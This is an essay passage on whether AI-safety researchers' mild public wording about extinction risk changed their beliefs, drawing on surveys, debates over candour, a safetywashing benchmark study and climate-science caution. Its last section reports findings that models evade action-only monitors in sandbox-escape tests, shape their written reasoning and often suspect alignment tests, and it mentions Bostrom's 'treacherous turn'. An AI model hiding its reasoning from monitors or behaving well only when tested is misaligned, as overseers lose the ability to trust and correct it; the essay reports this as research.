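Only the first researcher speaks, because everyone else is waiting to hear from more colleagues, and the department looks calm. Now suppose that one of the two people who were waiting for two colleagues to speak becomes slightly braver and needs only one. That person speaks, which is enough for the next, and so on until all ten have spoken. A visitor would think the department had panicked, although the only initial change was in one person's willingness to speak.

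In 2023, hundreds of people signed a statement about extinction risk from AI, while the typical answer in confidential surveys hardly moved. Many signatories may have been saying publicly what they already believed, but some of the best known, including Bengio, had changed their minds.

### Colleagues and attention

Researchers also take on the opinions of the people around them, whatever words they use in papers. In the 1930s the psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied Bennington College, where most students came from conservative families and most teachers were liberal. In the 1936 presidential election, 62% of first-year students favoured the Republican candidate, compared with 15% of third- and fourth-year students. Decades later, Newcomb and others found that most former students had kept their more liberal politics.

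Bennington resembles an academic career much more closely than an hour in a laboratory does, since the students spent years there and cared about the subject. But it is harder to interpret, because the teachers gave them arguments as well as disapproval, and because people had other reasons to reconsider their politics during the Depression.

If colleagues are the main influence, our researcher's estimate should drift towards her department's, even if she writes openly about extinction. It should rise again if she moves to an organisation full of worried people. Some of the highest estimates come from people at such organisations, who rarely have to defend them to sceptical colleagues, so social pressure may distort their beliefs too.

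She may also stop thinking about extinction. In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether a word in an English text is more likely to begin with K or to have K as its third letter. Most people wrongly chose the first, because words that begin with K are easier to think of. Tversky and Kahneman used the term "availability heuristic" for judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.

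A researcher who can publish on corrupted images but not on AI takeovers will spend her working days on corrupted images. She'll become very good at imagining how a classifier might fail, and takeover scenarios will start to feel remote. In 2023, AI researchers gave higher risk estimates when a question mentioned loss of control, which is some evidence that this mechanism operates in the field.

This kind of drift would be easy to reverse. If the researcher spent a few days rereading the arguments that once convinced her, her old estimate might well return. Changes caused by dissonance or socialisation should last longer, because she would have reasons for the milder view or friends who hold it.

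### Researchers whose concern survived

No researcher seems to have published an account of losing their concern because they wrote mildly for years. Hendrycks and Ngo each toned down a paper for academic readers and then returned to blunter language, which suggests that the milder writing didn't change their beliefs. They apparently knew what they had left out and why, and in the 2008 experiment, the people whose memories stayed accurate were those who had tailored their message for a practical purpose.

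But we would hear about these cases even if milder language did change what many researchers believe. A researcher who stays worried may eventually say so and explain the earlier wording, while one whose worry fades will go on writing about robustness and will probably feel that she has outgrown an exaggerated fear. Even if she wrote a sincere memoir, she could be wrong about why her views changed. Hendrycks and Ngo also returned to blunter language within a year or two, which is a short time compared with a career.

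*Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a 2023 online dialogue, gives a partial account of drift in policy work. A participant writing as OliviaJ recalls having had "a very similar rant" to one that accused cautious colleagues of lying, and says that moving to Washington brought more sympathy for people who work with government. OliviaJ describes a change of opinion about candour, not about the probability of extinction. The change could have come from the influence of new colleagues or from learning how government works. Both probably happened at once, and OliviaJ may not be able to separate them.

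### "Lying is cowardice"

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture wrote that they had met many people who privately thought progress towards AGI should stop, but considered this infeasible and publicly backed milder policies so that others would take them seriously. Leahy and Alfour objected in particular to support for "responsible scaling policies", under which companies promise to add safeguards as their models become more capable.

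Their argument is partly moral. They say that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, even if every sentence is true. They also think hiding beliefs fails as a strategy. People stay quiet because they believe the public won't tolerate their real opinion, but what the public will tolerate depends on what people like them are willing to say. Leahy and Alfour report that officials and others had often told them they were a minority even among safety researchers, which made their case harder to argue.

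Several replies dispute the facts. Christiano, whom the post criticises by name, answered that he had never hidden his views about the danger or about the advantages of going more slowly. Another commenter gave rough personal estimates of the chance of catastrophe under different policies:

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No particular policy assumed | 35% |
| A pause in scaling, by US executive order in 2024 | 25% |
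| A good regulator that enforces something like scaling policies | 5% |
| Strong international agreement to pause all AI progress for ten years or more | 3% |

Someone with these estimates is extremely worried but can still honestly campaign for a regulator, because a regulator is much easier to get than a worldwide pause. Support for a moderate policy is therefore poor evidence that a person is hiding an extreme belief or has given one up.

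A third commenter, who had spoken to a number of people in AI policy while evaluating a grant, largely confirmed the pattern. The commenter guessed that most of those who promoted regulation by talking about AI-designed bioweapons were more worried about an AI takeover, but led with bioweapons because listeners took them more seriously. The commenter didn't consider this lying, because these people were worried about bioweapons too, but thought it would become lying if they were asked directly about takeover and played it down. *On lies and liars*, a follow-up by one of the two, calls such defences of omission disappointing.

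Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made a similar charge in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He describes a dinner with an elected official where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing they said was that future AIs might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

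Soares thinks that when people hint at a danger as if they were ashamed of it, they teach listeners to find it shameful. His main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. After the governor vetoed it, a friend who had helped write the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too mild, because politicians thought big companies were using it to regulate away their competitors. He admits that they both interpreted the same events as support for what they already thought.

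He also cites the reception of his own book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as evidence. Of about seven national security professionals they approached for an endorsement, five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. But most people in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. The same friend found the endorsements surprising, but noted that bluntness could work in 2025 even if it would have failed in 2023.

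In the discussion under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares also objected to the word "risk". He wrote that if a car is heading for a cliff, a passenger who mentions "gravity risks" instead of shouting "STOP" is being a bit cowardly. He added that a phrase like "extreme risks" lets a speaker treat the danger as tiny on Monday and large on Tuesday. Vague language could plausibly affect belief this way, since someone who never has to commit to a number may not notice their estimate changing.

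In the same discussion, a commenter suggested that people who spend their time debating whether the chance of disaster is 25% or 90% come to think of themselves as uncertain, and "forget that they're actually quite confident" that the race to build superintelligence is reckless. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, doubted that the effect was big and said he knew nobody who spoke timidly to officials for that reason. Others said timid speech was very common. All of them were relying on personal impressions, and the hypothesis attributes the change to arguments among worried people, not to writing for sceptics.

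Shlegeris had a separate objection to Soares's advice. He agreed that people should state their concerns plainly, but thought they shouldn't act as if a belief is obvious when it isn't obvious to the listener, because the listener will feel less free to disagree.

Soares, Leahy and Alfour are angry at people whose words are milder than their beliefs. If they describe those people correctly, the people stayed concerned through years of understatement, which counts against the idea that mild language weakens concern. Their accounts are better evidence that understatement can produce pluralistic ignorance, in which each worried person thinks few others are worried. But all three writers were campaigning for bolder action, so they had a reason to think many silent people agreed with them.

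### Drift or learning?

A researcher who becomes less worried over ten years may have good reasons. She has worked with real systems and may have seen that they follow instructions better than early writers on AI risk expected, or that engineers usually catch the failures those writers predicted. Ignoring such evidence to protect an old opinion would be irrational.

Suppose she starts with a 20% estimate of catastrophe. She thinks a new generation of models has a 90% chance of behaving well in tests if AI will turn out fine, and a 45% chance if it will not. The models behave well. Her new estimate should be

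(0.20 × 0.45) / (0.20 × 0.45 + 0.80 × 0.90) ≈ 11%.

A colleague who learned nothing and just grew used to milder words might also go from 20% to 11%, and a survey would record the same two numbers for both.

If the models had behaved badly, however, the first researcher's estimate should have risen to about 58%. Her two possible estimates, weighted by how likely she thought each result was, average exactly 20%. So a person who reasons well can't expect a few more years of work to make her calmer. If she does expect it, because she has watched it happen to everyone who joined her department, she should either lower her estimate now or suspect the process.

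A group's average level of concern can still change. Researchers mostly see the same models, and if those turn out well, everyone can reasonably become less worried together. It helps to ask what changed a person's mind and whether it bears on a particular step in the argument. Turner, for example, gave a specific technical reason for turning against his own theorems about power. Such an explanation isn't proof, because people are good at finding reasons afterwards, but someone who drifted without learning anything would struggle to give one that a colleague could check.

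The two processes can also mix. A researcher who can publish only on robustness will collect a lot of evidence about robustness and very little about whether models deceive their developers. She may update correctly on all of it and still end up overconfident, because what she sees depends on what reviewers like. Drift can also move a researcher towards the truth by accident, if the original 20% she got from worried friends was too high.

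### A study that could decide it

The most informative study would follow doctoral students for about ten years, starting before their first paper. Each year the students would privately give their probability of extinction from AI, in several formats because wording has such a large effect, and say what had changed their minds. They would also report where they worked, whom they worked with, and whether they regarded their wording as tactical. Coders who couldn't see these answers would classify how each student's papers, talks and forum posts described the risk.

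The order of events matters most. If mild wording affects belief, then among students with the same estimate in one year, those who write more mildly should give lower estimates in the next. If people write mildly because they have already become less worried, the drop in their estimates should come first. The different mechanisms would also leave different traces:

| Mechanism | What the study would find |
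|---|---|
| Self-persuasion through writing | Estimates fall after people write arguments for calm, not merely after they leave extinction out |
| Tuning to an audience | They fall among people who trust their reviewers, and hardly at all among those who call their wording tactical |
| Preference falsification | Veterans' private answers stay level, but their students start lower |
| Socialisation | Estimates follow a change of department in either direction, whatever people write |
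| Attention | Estimates recover after a few days spent on the arguments |
| Learning | They move after particular results, sometimes upwards, and people can say which results |

Researchers choose their own words, so even in this study, an apparent effect of language could come from some other difference between people. It would help to include a small experiment in which the organisers randomly assign half the participants to present their current project as work on robustness and the other half as work on existential risk, then ask both groups for their estimates a week and a year later. This would resemble the tuition-fee experiment, but the participants would know the subject well and the wait would be much longer.

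It would need a lot of people. Suppose that individual estimates typically change by about 10 percentage points over the period (the standard deviation), and that mild wording lowers them by an average of 2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, the study would need about

n ≈ 15.7 × (10 / 2)² ≈ 390

people in each group at the end. When Zhang and colleagues wrote to the 2016 survey's respondents three years later, 24% replied. At that rate the study would have to start with about 1,600 people in each group, so it would have to pay participants well enough to keep them.

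No published study seems to have repeatedly asked AI researchers for their private views and also recorded what they wrote. The monthly expert panel that began in 2025 comes closest. Its organisers could code the language in members' papers fairly easily, since the papers are public, but they would be starting after many researchers had begun to speak openly.

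## Was the reframing sound scientific discipline or a distortion?

Describing existential-risk research as ordinary engineering could have made the research better or worse, whether or not it changed anyone's beliefs. Some people think the engineering problems turned loose speculation into claims researchers could test. Others think they drew researchers into work that is easy to publish but does little to prevent extinction. Critics from AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as bias and surveillance, think a speculative agenda gained the respectability of engineering without earning it. A study of climate science raises the further worry that scientific caution is itself a bias that leads experts to understate disasters.

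### Problems small enough to test

The case for reframing as good discipline rests on three premises:

1. Researchers make reliable progress only when experiments or proofs can show them that they are wrong.
2. Nobody can experiment on a superintelligent machine yet, but many people can experiment on a small program.
3. What they learn from the small program applies, at least in part, to the dangerous machine.

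Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who took leave from the University of Texas to work on safety at OpenAI, defended working on problems where mathematics or experiment can reveal mistakes in a 2022 blog post, "Reform AI Alignment". He counted himself among the "Reform" worriers about AI, who work this way, and contrasted them with "Orthodox" ones. He also expected AI systems to make clumsy attempts at deception before they made successful ones, which would give researchers something to study. Hendrycks and Woodside similarly urged safety researchers that year to work on small versions of the large problems and to measure their progress.

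The philosopher David Thorstad takes a similar view. He has argued on his blog that much influential writing on existential risk appeared in reports and forum posts with little or no serious peer review, and that readers should trust it less for that reason. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a milder version of the point, arguing that worried researchers shed academia's baggage "and, perhaps, some of its strengths" by building their own intellectual ecosystem.

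The argument needs criticism, though, and peer review is only one source of it. ICLR's reviewers missed the bugs that Chandna and colleagues later found in a paper on misleading models, and Turner used a forum to publish the harshest criticism of his own power-seeking theorems.

The premise that lessons carry over is harder to defend. Critch and Krueger warned that a method that works on today's systems might fail on far more powerful ones. Reframing makes this difficult to check. If an author describes a robot's vase without saying that it stands for everything a powerful AI might ignore, readers won't know to ask whether the comparison is any good.

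The three premises are therefore a good reason to study small problems, but not to hide the motive for studying them. An author can include the motive and label it as a motive, as the inventors of dropout did with their speculation about sexual reproduction. Researchers usually defend leaving it out by saying that reviewers might object, which may be sensible career advice but has nothing to do with scientific discipline.

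### Work that looks like progress

Yudkowsky argued in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022) that the usual scientific methods would not be enough. Scientists normally learn by trying things and failing, but he thought a sufficiently powerful system with the wrong goals would kill everyone the first time it failed badly. He added that techniques that had worked on weaker systems might stop working at that point. He also thought that most people in AI safety had chosen problems on which they could appear to succeed and publish a paper.

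Yudkowsky and Aaronson disagree most clearly in their forecasts of whether there will be a second try. The accusation about publishing is easier to check. Silva and Oduro found very few safety papers on topics such as scheming and control. Yudkowsky would have predicted this, but one would also expect few papers if those topics were new and difficult.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested the related suspicion that some research labelled as safety work measures only how capable a model is. They combined 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics and common sense, into one score for each model. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores on which the models differ most. This combined score captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models.

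They then ranked the models by this score and by their results on each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. Suppose five models keep the same order on both lists, except that the top two swap places. The differences in rank are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the formula for five models gives

1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9

or a correlation of 90%. Ren and colleagues scored every test so that a higher result meant a safer model. A negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

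| What the test is meant to show | Test | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in supervising AI that knows more than its supervisors | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Helpfulness in conversation | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Equal treatment of people in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
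| Resisting prompts written to get round safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Behaving well in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the correlation between any two ordinary tests of ability was 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests mostly measured ability. A company could do better on those tests by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues cite Google DeepMind, which reported scores from part of a bias test called BBQ as a safety measure. BBQ includes that part, a set of questions with clear answers, only for contrast.

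The high correlations are fairly secure, but the borderline ones are not. Ren and colleagues call a correlation low if it is below 40%, but with 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% could come from a true value anywhere between about zero and 70%. A high correlation suggests that a property will probably improve as models do, so safety researchers might do more good working on something else, but it doesn't make the property unimportant.

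The study supports the charge of distortion less clearly than its title suggests. Several of the worst results are in subjects that worried researchers developed themselves. Ren and colleagues describe "scalable oversight", the supervision of superhuman systems, as popular among effective altruists at Google DeepMind and Anthropic and little studied elsewhere. Its two tests had correlations of 77.7% and 88.8%. Resistance to deliberate attacks, the sort of topic people chose because it was respectable, did much better on this measure when the attacks were modern. These results don't fit very well with the usual account of reframing, in which worried people drift from the real problem towards conventional work.

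Ren and colleagues partly blame abstract argument. For most areas, they listed plausible reasons why the area would or wouldn't be separate from general ability, and found that such reasoning predicted the measurements poorly. Someone might argue that a superintelligent system would never fall for a simple trick, so robustness will improve with intelligence. Among image classifiers, that was nearly right for naturally confusing photographs, where robustness had a 97.9% correlation with general ability, and wrong for deliberately altered ones, where the correlation was −41.8%. Ren and colleagues call alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research and want to replace it with measurement. The idea for the paper came from Hendrycks, who is very worried about extinction, and the paper is some of the better evidence for the discipline argument.

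They also say that some ordinary research gets called safety research because a well-known safety researcher did it, even though it is "one reframing and a new author list away" from looking like standard capabilities work. The label also appeals to companies that want to look responsible and academics who want grants. These incentives grew as safety became respectable, so they better explain the label's recent spread than why anyone avoided the word "extinction" in 2016. The study also left out transparency, anomaly detection and hidden triggers because those areas had no well-established tests. Those areas include some of the problems that Hendrycks had presented in ordinary terms in 2021, so the study's numbers don't show whether reframed work of that kind strayed from safety.

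### A borrowed reputation

Critics from AI ethics object to the agenda itself. They argue that its claims come from a small community with unusual values, that calling it "safety" gave it more standing than its evidence justified, and that this drew attention and money away from people already harmed by AI.

The fullest account of the community is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), which argues that online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions reinforce one another. It opens with an imagined student who joins a reading group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and then realises that one community has shaped most of these decisions. Ahmed and colleagues argue that people need to understand this culture to evaluate the claims it produces.

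A belief can come from a close-knit group and still be true, and for years deep learning was itself the project of a small, stubborn community. But the social history affects how much weight the evidence deserves. If the same few donors fund a forecast, a survey and a research agenda, and the people behind them read the same forums, then agreement among the three is much weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected sources.

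There is good evidence that the word "safety" made the agenda somewhat more respectable, because Krueger, who shares the concern about extinction, says people adopted it partly for that reason. But the experimenters earned whatever credit they got for showing that a boat goes round in circles, since readers can check that result without trusting Bostrom. Readers would be wrong to extend that credit to predictions about superintelligence that the experiments never tested.

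People have also complained about borrowing in the other direction. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Mike Solana of the venture capital firm Founders Fund called it "totally absurd" to use one term for both the survival of civilisation and the diversity of AI-generated pictures. He thought the confusion benefited people who cared about diversity. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, objected instead that even when Vice President Kamala Harris insisted on including threats to individuals and communities, her speech still tied policymaking to the idea of "safe AI".

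Ahmed and colleagues' article appeared in a journal issue whose editors also felt that mainstream computer science was closed to them. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes their view that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what people can say in the field's publications. Researchers worried about extinction have made much the same complaint about discussing that risk. Both groups could be right, since reviewers who want a benchmark will judge both social criticism and forecasts harshly.

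### Did talk of extinction distract people?

Lazar and Nelson's *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) pointed out that large companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. The British government had just put £100 million into a new taskforce on advanced models. Lazar and Nelson considered the technical agenda inadequate and wanted research on the social setting of AI as well as its engineering. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research.

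These facts don't show where the money would have gone otherwise. A company can cut one team and expand another for unrelated reasons. Open Philanthropy's donors gave to AI safety because they feared a catastrophe, and if nobody had mentioned extinction, they might have spent the money on pandemics rather than algorithmic discrimination.

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024), the mathematician Olle Häggström imagines two neighbouring fields that share a pool of attention. Suppose the pool holds 100 units, 40 for safety and 60 for ethics. If safety grows to 60 and the pool stays the same size, ethics drops to 40. But if the publicity makes more people care about AI in general and the pool grows to 130, ethics has 70 and is better off than before. We can't tell by logic alone which of these happened.

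Häggström cites Erich Grunewald's review of media coverage, funding and similar measures, which found that AI ethics gained attention and resources in 2023 after the open letters about extinction. The letters may not have caused the increase, because ChatGPT had arrived at about the same time. Häggström acknowledges in general terms that there are "plenty of confounders".

He also thinks the dispute is lopsided, because when he looked for people telling the other side to be quiet, he found many ethicists telling safety researchers to stop and very few examples of the reverse. He says he is closer to the safety side. In a part he labels speculative, he suggests that some ethicists began by joking about science fiction to seem level-headed, and repeated the joke until they believed it. Language would then have changed their beliefs, but he offers no evidence that this happened to anyone in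 particular, and critics could tell a similar story about people who repeat that AI will kill everyone.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the best experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people for three online studies, mostly in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated various outcomes.

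The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in two studies. The evidence on whether they distracted people from immediate harms was mixed. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest study, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the correction they could expect three or four to look significant at the usual 5% level even if the headlines had no effect. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

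This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias. It is much weaker evidence about money or lawmakers' time, because a person can rate both dangers as serious, while funders and lawmakers have to divide limited resources between them. Participants also answered straight after reading a handful of headlines, while the critics are worried about years of coverage.

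*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from immediate problems. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that blunt messages about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

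The charges of borrowed reputation and of distraction also apply to different kinds of behaviour. A researcher who writes "robustness" and never mentions extinction may gain undeserved standing for a hidden agenda, but she isn't drawing press attention to extinction. Complaints about distraction surged after the two open letters of spring 2023, when worried researchers were speaking openly.

### The fear of crying wolf

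Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued in *Climate change prediction* that caution, which scientists usually think of as a way to avoid bias, can itself be a bias. They called it "erring on the side of least drama". In their account, scientists value restraint and distrust emotion, so they ask for more evidence for dramatic conclusions than for dull ones. If so, scientists' errors will tend to fall on the reassuring side.

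Their evidence came from comparing old predictions with what happened. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, predicted that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year. Between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. For its 2007 report, the IPCC did not trust its models of how quickly the polar ice sheets might slide into the sea, so it left out any future acceleration in that flow and projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. Soon afterwards, some individual scientists estimated up to two metres.

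Brysse and colleagues also show how a false alarm can make scientists more careful. In February 1992, NASA warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a spokesman said it would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". A severe Arctic ozone hole formed in 2011.

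In one of their interviews, Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that for many of the IPCC's scenarios, scientists' own best guesses were worse than the ones in the report. If he was right, respected scientists working on a well-established danger published milder estimates than the ones they believed.

The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019) was not persuaded by the theory. In *The best case for worst case scenarios*, he called the evidence "weak tea" and thought the examples showed a preference for things scientists can calculate rather than a dislike of drama. He also recalled dramatic predictions that deserved to fail, such as the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice. Some researchers had forecast this by extending a curve, and critics objected because the forecast had no basis in physics. A commenter signing as "stefan" replied that scientists who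 take bold positions risk ridicule and lost credibility, and that reports written by consensus tend towards what everyone can accept.

Brysse and colleagues' examples are less one-sided than their conclusion. The IPCC's first report overestimated warming and sea-level rise, and the IPCC's later temperature predictions were about right. Several of the reviews Brysse and colleagues cite also rely on overlapping data.

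Some of this applies well to machine learning. Reviewers seem to question predictions of danger more readily than claims that a system is weak, as Bowman complained. The 2015 research priorities were a group document that, like a consensus report, many people had to be willing to sign. The sharp shift in AI researchers' forecasts between 2022 and 2023 suggests that they have also underestimated progress.

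But the comparison fails on the most important question, the risk of extinction. Climate scientists can check their forecasts against yearly sea-level measurements, but nobody can check a forecast of extinction this way. Underestimating what machines can do is also different from underestimating the chance that they will kill everyone. Climate scientists agreed on the basic physics and argued mostly about how much would change and how fast, while AI researchers still disagree about whether capable systems will seek power at all. Ice-sheet researchers had already seen parts of the ice moving faster than their models predicted. In 2016, someone writing about superintelligence had examples such as a game-playing AI that drove a boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race.

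Schmidt also warns that if people assume scientists hide bad news, they can dismiss any expert who doubts the catastrophe they believe in. This applies at least as well to AI. People can then take both silence and open doubt from a sceptical researcher as signs of fear.

A cautious author can say that a risk is unproven and also that it deserves attention. A precaution is worth taking when the probability of disaster is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. If a safeguard costs $1 and would prevent a loss of $1,000, it is worthwhile at any probability above 0.1%, which is far too low to call the disaster an established finding. *Big bang, low bar* makes this point against an editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday. The worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Leaving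 the risk out altogether lets readers assume its probability is zero.

### Is it still speculation?

A chair rejected the paper by Ngo and his co-authors as "too speculative". That objection covered several predictions at once: how future models would behave, what might follow if they became powerful, and how bad the result could be. By late 2026, researchers had measured much of the predicted behaviour.

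In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a forecast of how people's ability to oversee AI systems was likely to weaken. It drew on 25 interviews with experts at AI companies, governments, nonprofits and universities. The institute then tracked this weakening in pre-release tests of new models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

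Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. This works only if the written reasoning is a fair guide to what the model is doing. According to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed environments for running programs), the models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test.

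That last figure bears on the step in Ngo's argument about models that behave well only while people are checking. If a model detects signs that it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will behave outside the test, though it may behave just as well there.

These results don't establish the whole argument. The testers told the models to escape, so the experiment measured ability, not inclination. Summerfield and colleagues' warning about apes and sign language still applies to anyone who describes such a model as scheming. The institute made both the forecast and the measurements, and some of the same people worked on each, though it published the forecast first. It does report that agents sometimes misbehave without being told to, and it mentions recent incidents, including one during its own testing.

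The evidence is much thinner for the later steps. No test shows that a system that evades a weak monitor could defeat a government and several companies trying to stop it, or that people could never recover control. Extinction can only be forecast, since nobody would survive to observe it. An editor in 2026 could reasonably ask an author to defend a 20% chance of human extinction, but would have a poor case for calling a sentence about models evading oversight speculative.

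Engineers produced these measurements the way Aaronson and Hendrycks recommended, by running small tests that could have come out the other way. But someone had to think of the danger before anyone could test for it. In 2014, Bostrom described how an AI might hide its aims or abilities until it was strong enough to act, which he called the "treacherous turn". Even Ren and colleagues, who want measurement to replace alignment theory, accept that speculation can help people spot possible failures early. If everyone who took Bostrom seriously had written only about noisy data and misleading images, and their students had read nothing else, the institute's testers might not have known what to look for.
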